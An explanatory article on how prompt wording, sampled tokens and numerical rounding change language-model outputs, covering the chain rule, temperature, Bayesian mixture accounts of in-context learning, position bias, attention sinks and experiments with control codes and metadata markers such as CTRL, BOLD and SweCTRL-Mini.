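# How prompt wording and single early tokens change what a language model writes

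## How a language model continues a text and what counts as a small change

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating that computation, one piece at a time. Each piece depends on everything before it, so a small edit near the start (a synonym in the question, a stray space, a different first word in the answer) can change everything that follows. Often only the phrasing changes, but sometimes the edit changes the subject, the genre, or what the model goes on to do. People who test or build on these systems want to know how often these larger changes happen. Researchers study much of this under the name *prompt sensitivity*, meaning how much a model's output changes when someone rewords a request without changing what it asks for.

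### One token at a time

The pieces, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In English, a token is usually a word or close to it. Words in other languages break into more tokens. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The text a model starts from is the *prompt*, and the text it adds is the *continuation*. Given any text, the network outputs a *next-token distribution*, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the textbook's simplified example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

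Suppose the program picks "all". It appends the word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length, and its general form is the chain rule:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so how far an early token's influence reaches depends on how the model computes each factor. In older models, each token depended directly on only the last few tokens, a simplification that *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) presents alongside the full formula. Current large models don't make this simplification. Their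 input can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the first is still part of the input when the network computes the last.

The network supplies only probabilities. A separate step, *decoding*, picks the token. The usual method is *sampling*, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. A setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The network first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token, its *logit*, and the program converts the scores like this:

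$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin show how temperature changes the probabilities of the four words above, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The probability of "all" is 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and the result is *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token. The textbook describes greedy decoding as deterministic, with the same context always yielding the same string. This is true mathematically but often fails on real machines, for a reason explained below.

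### Base models, chat models and the word "early"

The first stage of training produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. Further training on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between responses, turns it into a *chat model*, which answers as an assistant.

The further training changes the probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, explains that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, just as a base model does. Software converts the conversation into one string before passing it to the network. The string typically contains, in order, a marker for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the instructions themselves, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model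 continues from there. If the developer leaves out the last marker, some chat models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Models that reason before they answer work the same way. In the format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, the reasoning comes between the question and the answer in the same sequence. So when such a model computes the fiftieth token of its answer, its input consists of the system instructions, the user's message, its own reasoning and the first 49 tokens of the answer. Because the unfinished answer is part of the input, some developers write its first few tokens themselves, for example the opening bracket and first field of a data record, and let the model complete it.

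"Early" can therefore mean early in the whole sequence or early in the answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt of Claude Opus 4, a chat model from 2025, ran to 1,700 words. The first token of that model's answer came after the system prompt and the user's message, so it was early in the answer but late in the sequence. Changing the start of the prompt is a different intervention from changing the start of the answer, and experimental results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

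### Four kinds of small change

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives two story openings as an illustration, not an experiment: "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship". They differ by one word, but the stories that follow should have little in common.

Changing "hotel" to "spaceship" is a *one-word change of meaning*, and the model should continue the story differently. People who write about Billy in a spaceship are more likely to mention airlocks than people who put him in a hotel, so a model that predicts text well has to give airlocks a higher probability after "spaceship". A model that wrote the same story after both openings would be defective. Whether a large effect from a single word is evidence of a fault therefore depends on what the word means.

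Changing "Billy woke up in a hotel" to "Billy awoke in a hotel" is a *meaning-preserving change*, because a human reader takes the same thing from both. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, test a range of such changes, including synonyms, keyboard typos, doubled spaces and paraphrases. If a doubled space changes the answer to a question with one right answer, something is wrong. When the request is open-ended, it is less clear whether a change in the output is a fault. "Awoke" is a little more literary than "woke up", so a model that continues in a more literary style is arguably responding to a real difference. A jump from holiday stories to science fiction would be harder to justify. Bigelow and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a surprising result, in which "Billy woke up in a" leads to a summer vacation and "Billy woke up in the" leads to science fiction.

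A small change can also be *a different token drawn by chance*, with no edit to the prompt. Sampling twice from the prompt "Billy woke up in a" might give "hotel" in one run and "spaceship" in the other, and each run continues accordingly. This variety is the purpose of sampling when a model writes stories, but it can cause factual errors, as another example from the same paper shows. A model asked for the current British head of state might first write that the current year is 2021, or that it is 2024, and so name Queen Elizabeth or King Charles. Either name follows correctly from the year, so the mistake comes from drawing the wrong year. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people may differ from models here, because a person who says "hole" by accident when they meant "hotel" won't usually change the story to fit, while a language model might.

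Greedy decoding removes the chance draw, but the text can still vary because of *a numerical difference in the computation*. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This split produced only two groups, so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later. When the company made the order of additions independent of batch size, all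 1,000 texts were identical.

Rounding changes which token greedy decoding picks only where the top two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so greedy decoding picked a different word. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which means the higher probability was at most about 1.05 times the lower.

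Even if few tokens flip, many answers can contain a flip. In bfloat16, a coarser number format in common use, the number of flips rose to 320, about 1% of positions. If positions were independent, a 100-token answer would contain at least one flip about 63% of the time. This unwanted variation makes results harder to reproduce, but the alternative text need not be worse. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" can both be correct, since Queens is in New York City.

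A researcher who rewords a prompt, runs each version once and gets two different answers can't yet attribute the difference to the wording. Random sampling could have caused it at ordinary temperatures, and numerical rounding could have caused it at temperature 0. The researcher also needs to run the original prompt many times to see how much its answers vary.

### Three ways to measure the effect

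The *spread of test scores* is the most common measure. The researcher gives a model the same test under several conditions, usually several wordings, and reports the range or standard deviation of its accuracy. It works for hardware as well. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format. (The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is a little under three of them.)

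Score spread is easy to understand, but it can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings, the spread is zero, yet as many as 60 questions may have switched between right and wrong.

One can instead compare the *next-token distributions* after two prompts, which takes only one run of the network per prompt. Liu and Chu use a narrow version, tracking only the log probability of a single token, normally the correct answer. Any measure of this kind covers only the next token. A model may switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" and then write the same answer, so the distance can be large even though the change doesn't matter. A small distance can also lead to a different text if it makes one word slightly more likely.

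The most direct measure of whether a continuation changes its subject or only its surface is the distance between *outcome distributions*. The researcher samples many continuations from each starting text, labels each one by its result (a final answer, a topic, an action) and computes the share of each label. Bigelow and colleagues use such distributions, weighted by the model's own probabilities, to look for *forking tokens*, which are generated tokens whose replacement by another likely token greatly changes the outcome. The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of labels. Two different hotel stories count as the same outcome if the labels are "realistic" and "science fiction", but almost any two stories would count as different outcomes if the label were the exact wording.

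Take invented numbers. After "hotel", 90% of the continuations are realistic and 10% are science fiction. After "spaceship" the shares are 20% and 80%. Call the two distributions $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $Q=(0.2,\,0.8)$. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12(0.7+0.7)=0.7$$

This measure runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the continuations would have to change their label to turn one set of shares into the other.

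The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their average $M$, here $(0.55,\,0.45)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The sum for $P$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.293. The sum for $Q$ is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.258. Their average, the divergence, is about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.40 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they share no outcome. It is the average information, in bits, that one continuation's label gives about which of the two openings produced it, if both were equally likely beforehand.

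Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks faster than total variation distance as effects get smaller. Compared with the example, a shift from 0.9/0.1 to 0.8/0.2 has a seventh of the total variation distance (0.1), but its Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.01 nats) is nearly 28 times smaller. Some authors also report the square root of the divergence, which would turn the example's 0.40 bits into 0.63. Bigelow and colleagues instead use the straight-line distance between the two lists of shares, which is 0.99 in the example and, with two outcomes, always about 1.4 times the total variation distance.

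All of these distances also apply to next-token distributions, where the network gives the probabilities exactly. Outcome shares, however, are estimated from samples, and random variation makes the estimated distance too large on average. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely outcomes, two sets of 30 continuations from that same prompt will differ by a total variation distance of about 0.1 on average. A reported distance of 0.1 from samples of that size is therefore no evidence that the prompt made any difference.

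## Theory: why one token can redirect what follows

A reader who sees "Preheat the oven" expects a recipe, and recognising the recipe makes the next few lines much easier to guess. Identifying the kind of text likewise helps a network that predicts text of every kind. This may explain why a small edit can have a large effect. If one token changes which kind of text seems most likely, it changes the prediction of everything that follows.

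### The continuation as a mixture

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their illustration, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples. They argue that training text contains many short biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name. The examples make a biography the most likely source of the prompt, so the model continues it as one.

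In this theory, each document has a hidden variable that shapes the whole text. Xie and colleagues call it a concept, and here it can stand for a kind of document, such as a recipe or a court judgment. Writing $k$ for the kind, the next-token distribution is a mixture:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_k p(x_t\mid x_{<t},k)\;p(k\mid x_{<t})$$

The first factor is the prediction one would make knowing the kind. The second is the probability of that kind given the text so far. The formula also holds if a whole continuation replaces the single token $x_t$. A new token can therefore change what comes next within a kind, as "hotel" makes a lobby more likely, or change how probable each kind is, which is how a holiday story might turn into science fiction.

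The weights follow Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write as odds. For two kinds, A and B:

$$\frac{p(A\mid x_{\le t})}{p(B\mid x_{\le t})}=\frac{p(A\mid x_{<t})}{p(B\mid x_{<t})}\times\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},A)}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},B)}$$

So each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities in the two kinds. Researchers often call the weight on a kind the model's *belief* in it, a technical term that doesn't imply awareness.

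### When a single token decides

Suppose a story has reached "Billy walked to the", and the next token is "airlock". Say this token has a probability of 0.02 in science fiction and 0.0002 in a holiday story (the numbers are invented), a ratio of 100. If the two genres were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favor of science fiction, so the probability that the story is science fiction is about 0.99.

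Suppose three pages about a beach resort have already put the odds against science fiction at 1,000 to 1. The same token brings them only to 10 to 1 against, which is a probability of 0.09 that the text is science fiction. The token is probably part of a joke about the hotel's front door.

Later text can also reverse a belief of 0.99. Ten further tokens, each twice as likely in a holiday story as in science fiction, divide the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which lowers the belief from 0.99 to 0.09, though none would stand out on its own. Seven such tokens would be enough to bring it below one half.

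A single token therefore determines the kind of text only if it is much more common in one kind than in the others, the text before it fits several kinds, and the text after it doesn't outweigh it. An early token is powerful mainly because there is little evidence before it. Its position is not an advantage in itself, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. Some developers create such tokens on purpose by starting each training document with a marker of its source or genre.

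The same arithmetic applies to changes that preserve meaning, such as "awoke" for "woke up". If "awoke" is 1.5 times as common in literary fiction as in other stories, it raises the probability of literary fiction from 0.50 to 0.60. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against literary fiction, the probability barely changes. So a synonym should redirect a text only if different kinds of writing were already about equally probable, or if the synonym is much more common in one kind than in others.

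Xie and colleagues proved a narrower result. A prompt made of examples is unlike ordinary text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They showed that a perfect predictor of the training text will still make the best possible prediction, given enough examples, if each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. The proof assumes that no separator between examples, such as a line break, is much more likely under one concept than another. That assumption is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes cases where minor formatting is itself a strong clue to the concept.

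The same paper also describes small networks trained on artificial documents generated from five hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when all the training documents came from one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. This supports the idea that learning from the prompt depends on having distinct kinds of text in the training data. The results didn't fit the theory perfectly, since reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, even with data built to match the theory.

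### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Even odds become 0, "airlock" adds about 4.6, and the ten contrary tokens subtract 6.9. To get back to a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Adding 2 to log-odds of −6 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which few people would notice. Adding 2 to log-odds of −1 raises it from 27% to 73%. Evidence can therefore build up steadily with almost no visible effect until one more piece, no stronger than the rest, changes what the model does in most runs. Greedy decoding makes the jump sharper. If the choice is between "Yes" and "No", moving the log-odds of "Yes" from −0.1 to 0.1 raises its probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%, but switches the output from "No" to "Yes" every time.

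Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether different influences on a model really add up like this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, the prompt contained between 0 and 128 similar questions, with answers that fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers also used *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations while it runs. They obtained the vector by subtracting the average activations for contrasting answers from those for answers that fit the persona. Their formula is:

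$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is the odds that the model answers as the persona would, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, so it plays the part of the prior. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The persona takes over where the log-odds reach zero, at

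$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 5% after 4 examples, 18% after 9, 50% after 16 and 82% after 25. Steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds moves the crossover, where the probability is 50%, from 16 examples to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of their data, then predicted the crossover at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Predicting held-out data is a much better test than explaining results afterwards, but most of these predictions were for steering strengths between ones already tried with the same personas, and none covered a new persona or a reworded question. The unit of evidence is also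 a whole example rather than a token. The constants describe behaviour averaged over many random sets of examples, so the model could behave quite differently on a single prompt. The formula failed under very strong steering, where the answers moved towards an even split between "Yes" and "No". In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Tokens drawn by chance

The network processes a randomly sampled token the same way it processes one that a person typed, and nothing marks a token in the answer as accidental. A chance token therefore counts as evidence about the kind of text being written, just as a deliberate one would.

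Suppose again that the prompt is "Billy walked to the" and the two kinds are equally likely. The probability of drawing "airlock" is the average of 0.02 and 0.0002, or about 1%. In that 1% of runs, the probability that the text is science fiction jumps from 0.5 to 0.99, even though nobody has supplied any new information. Across the other 99% it averages 0.495, so the overall average is still exactly 0.5.

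A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" can compare the word with what they meant to say. In the mixture account, a model has only weights on possible stories before it samples a token, so "airlock" can't be a slip from a story it had already chosen. (Evidence that some models plan certain words in advance complicates this.) A model can still write "sorry, I meant the lobby", because people write such things, but the correction is another possible continuation and appears only if the text so far makes it probable.

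This creates a difference between prompts and continuations. In a prompt, the person writing it chooses the ten tokens after "airlock" and may well write about the beach. In a continuation, the model draws those tokens itself, with 99% of the weight on science fiction, so they will usually fit science fiction too. For an ideal mixture predictor, the probability of a holiday story starts at 0.01 and must still average 0.01 over all runs, so a reversal to 0.91 can happen in at most 0.01/0.91 of runs, or about 1.1%.

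A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about sampling. If you take the difference at each step between the token drawn and the probabilities it came from, the running total of these differences averages zero. The spread of the total grows by $1-p$ for each token drawn with probability $p$, so a near-certain token adds almost nothing and a token with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.7. In the paper's experiments, models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters matched the formula closely. But the result would hold even for a model with absurd predictions, so it is not evidence that models weigh up different kinds of document.

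Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran a more demanding test. They gave models 50 coin-flip results, let them generate more, and checked whether the models' own flips shifted later predictions on average. An ideal Bayesian reasoner's flips wouldn't, because flips it generates contain no new information about the coin. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they reported on except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

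These models are old, and a list of coin flips is very different from a story. But if the same drift occurs in prose, a model's own random choices could move its text towards some subjects more often than its initial weights imply, and the 1.1% limit would no longer hold.

### Why position matters in a real network

In a real network, unlike in the arithmetic of odds, a token's position matters, partly because of how the network moves information between tokens. Most current language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers in which every token has its own vector of numbers. In each layer, a step called *attention* computes a weighted average of information for each token. A *causal mask* limits this average to information from the token itself and the ones before it.

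The mask gives early tokens more influence. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it, then after one layer the third token's vector is one third each of the first, second and third. The second layer averages the resulting vectors, which all contain some of the first token, so the third token's vector becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After three layers the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%.

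Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100% whatever the text is about. The proof covers attention-only networks whose only information about position comes from the mask. Common methods of encoding position make attention favour nearby tokens and so work against this effect. In experiments with small attention-only networks, adding layers still increased the preference for early positions under every encoding they tried.

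Large models don't collapse onto the first token in this way. One reason is the *residual connection*, which adds each token's old vector back in after the attention step. Suppose each layer in the three-token example keeps 80% of the old vector and takes 20% from attention. After three layers, the third token's vector is 19% first token, 16% second and 65% third, so the second token now counts least.

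Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to the theory and compared it with ten models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a tiny change to each input token would affect the probability of the predicted next token. The influence was spread widely over the text and often U-shaped, highest at the start and end. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the average distance between theory and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

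Other things being equal, then, an edit at the start of a prompt should matter more than one in the middle. This is an average tendency across many passages, and a word's effect also depends on the word itself. This bias doesn't explain why the first token of an *answer* would matter. After a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the answer's first token is in the middle of the sequence, where the bias gives it the least influence. If the answer is still following the course that token set, a more likely reason is that the tokens in between all followed from it and are now evidence for the same course.

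### Why models attend to the first position

Attention weights don't directly measure a token's influence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first position in a typical prompt. That position usually holds a start-of-text marker, which is identical for every prompt and so carries no information about what a particular prompt says.

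Attention multiplies each weight by a *value vector*, and the first position's value vector is very short, so attending to that position adds almost nothing to the output. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.04, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.2. Barbero and colleagues describe one attention unit in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the start marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors at the first position, and notes that the token there need not be a special marker.

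Barbero and colleagues argue that this idling makes a model less sensitive to small edits because it slows the mixing of information between tokens. They changed single words in the input of Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors of the other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, but some of that extra sensitivity could arise because Gemma no longer works properly without the marker. In a small model that they had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Either way, heavy attention to the first position is no reason to think that the first word of a prompt controls the answer.

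### How well real models fit the account

An ideal Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion from the same independent evidence in any order, but language models often don't. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. Conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to update their beliefs as a Bayesian would didn't remove the deviations from the ideal.

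Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such failures are a matter of degree. They compared models' predictions with the Bayesian answer and with a cruder method that treats observed frequencies as probabilities, so that after three heads in a row it gives tails no chance. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer. Chlon and colleagues traced the effects of order to the way the network encodes position, which seems a plausible source for an error unrelated to content.

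The mixture formula also requires a model to be good both at judging the kind of text and at using that judgement to predict. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of clues, but they weren't reliably better at predicting the outcomes that depended on it.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models asked to state probabilities generally broke Bayes' rule when they didn't reason before answering, while modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in a task with a known answer. Stating probabilities is a different skill from implicitly weighing kinds of text, so a model could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still write in another genre because its first word was different.

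So the account is at best an approximation, like many useful theories. Its flexibility is a bigger problem. If a doubled space turned a holiday story into science fiction, a defender could say that doubled spaces must be common in old science fiction typescripts. Falck and colleagues had to restrict their test to short runs partly because a model might start treating the text as something other than a list of coin flips, and a defender could use the same possibility to excuse almost any failure.

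The remedy is to fix the kinds and the numbers in advance, as Bigelow and colleagues did for examples and steering vectors. For a single token, a researcher could sample continuations of an ambiguous opening and find that, for example, 10% are science fiction. Separately, the researcher could measure the token's probability after clear science fiction openings and clear holiday story openings, and find that it is 20 times as likely after the science fiction ones. Adding the token to the ambiguous opening should then change the odds of science fiction from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69% of continuations. A result of 15% or 98% would count against the account. If the ratio for a doubled space were close to 1, the share should stay near 10%, and a large shift would need another explanation, such as the network handling an unusual token badly.

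## Experiments that put a marker of source or genre at the start

The most direct way to show that one early token can determine the kind of text a model writes is to train a model with tokens meant for that purpose. Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce did this in *CTRL* (2019). Their model, also called CTRL, has 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest publicly released language model of its time. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text from sources including Wikipedia, old books, Amazon reviews, news sites and 45 Reddit forums. They cut this text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a *control code* for the source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror, at the start of each sequence.

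### The same prompt under different codes

CTRL learns the probability of a text $x$ given a code $c$:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

This is the chain rule with every factor also conditioned on the code, so the model doesn't have to infer the kind of text from the words.

Given the code Relationships and the prompt "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a neighbour who acts like a jerk. Given the code Legal and the same prompt, it wrote about a neighbour's threat to sue over the use of a swimming pool. It continued the prompt "A knife" with a scene involving a weeping spider under Horror, and with a satisfied customer's review and a rating of 4.0 under Reviews.

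Some of the training texts began with their web address, so an address can also serve as a code. Keskar and colleagues made up the address of a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year in it. With 2007 the model wrote about Bush and Blair, with 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and with 2018 about Trump and May.

These examples show that a single token can set the genre and subject of a whole passage. Keskar and colleagues chose them by hand and didn't count how often a code produced the wrong kind of text, so we can't judge from them how reliable the effect is.

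### Running the model in reverse

Because CTRL gives the probability of a text under each code, Bayes' rule can turn it round and give the probability of each code for a text:

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

To find which source a sentence resembles, one places the sentence after each code, multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and compares the products. For example, a sentence might have a probability of 3 in a trillion after Science and 1 in a trillion after Horror (invented numbers). If those were the only two codes and equally likely beforehand, the sentence would have a 75% probability of coming from Science. Keskar and colleagues gave all codes the same prior probability because using their true shares of the training data favoured the large sources too heavily.

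The rankings are mostly sensible. The top source for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet is Project Gutenberg, a collection of old books, and the top source for a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent is a legal advice forum. But punctuation can change the rankings. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources are Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, the top source is a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum drops out of the top three.

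The wording is identical, so the change must come from how likely each source is to put a full stop there. Perhaps people asking for explanations tend to leave it out of their titles. A change that doesn't affect the meaning can therefore be evidence of a text's source, as the theory allows. Keskar and colleagues report only the order of the sources, though, and if the leading ones were nearly tied, a very small difference could have reordered them.

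### Measuring how much a code changes

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, ran CTRL at a much larger scale. They were looking for social bias in several models, and took 23,679 prompts from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". CTRL continued the prompts under three codes: Wikipedia, Opinion (from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views) and Thought (from a forum for passing thoughts). A classifier then labelled the *regard* of some of the continuations, meaning whether they put the person in a good or a bad light. These are the shares for prompts that name African Americans and European Americans:

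| Code | African American, positive | African American, negative | European American, positive | European American, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21.8% | 25.0% | 22.5% | 25.1% |
| Opinion | 12.0% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 33.2% |
| Thought | 10.5% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 31.8% |

Changing the code from Wikipedia to Opinion roughly halves the share of positive texts and raises the share of negative texts by 8 or 9 percentage points. Under any one code, the two groups differ by less than one percentage point. For the African American prompts, the total variation distance between Wikipedia and Opinion is about 0.10.

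This effect is modest for a token trained to control the text, probably in part because every prompt came from Wikipedia. After the Opinion code, the model read six to nine words of encyclopedia prose, which suggested that the text was not an opinion piece. The effect also varies with the prompt. For prompts about male actors, 35.9% of the texts were positive under Wikipedia and 35.1% under Thought, but only 26.5% under Opinion.

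The study measured tone, so a text could have changed its subject completely and kept the same label. The labels are also imperfect. Dhamala and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between their sentiment labels and human ratings, and they didn't check the regard labels against human ratings.

Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *SweCTRL-Mini*, came closer to measuring genre. They trained a Swedish model about a third the size of CTRL, with one-token codes for 37 genres such as news, blogs and advertisements. For example, they intend the prompt "Stockholm is" to continue as an encyclopedia article after the Wikipedia code and in another style after another code, but they don't report this as a result. They also put a matching code at the end of each training text. If a generated text opens with the code for news and closes with the code for blogs, it has probably drifted from one genre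 to the other.

Most generated texts either ended with the right code or stopped before reaching one. The worst results were in genres with little training data, such as literature (297 documents) and simple Swedish (25). Texts that began with the code for economics blogs often ended with the code for economics news, a similar genre.

The filters had accidentally removed every technology blog from the training data but left the code for technology blogs in the vocabulary. When Kalpakchi and Boye used this untrained code, many of the texts ended with the wrong code, most often the one for Wikipedia or blogs. The untrained code stood in the same place as the others, so a token's position evidently isn't enough to control genre, and the model must also have seen the token in front of texts of that genre.

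Kalpakchi and Boye also judged 384 texts without knowing which system wrote each one. Of these, 96 came from GPT-3, a much larger model, and 96 from each of three settings of their own Swedish model. GPT-3 had no genre codes, yet none of its texts strayed from the requested genre or topic. Some of the Swedish model's texts did stray despite the codes, so a special token is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping to a genre. They strayed more often when a setting that discourages repeated words was stronger. A text has to repeat some words to stay on its subject, so that setting may counteract the code.

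### Web addresses as markers

Later researchers used *metadata*, the information that already comes with web text, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters matched a standard one trained on 50% more data. Replacing each site name with a random string worked equally well, so for this purpose the marker doesn't need to mean anything as long as it groups documents from the same source.

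The marker still had an effect after a final training stage that left it out. Gao and colleagues put different website addresses before 1,000 questions from each of several tests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan (a message board known for offensive posts) and 60.9% with that of a trivia site. On three other tests, the scores for the two sites differed by 4.0 to 4.6 points. These scores measure only accuracy, so the answers may have stayed on the same subject whichever address was used.

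In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts preceded by a web address, a quality score or a label for topic and format. The prompt "Paris is known for" produced a list of medical discoveries when it followed the address of a medical news site, four plain facts about the city when it followed the New York Times address, and chatty remarks about French film when it followed Reddit's.

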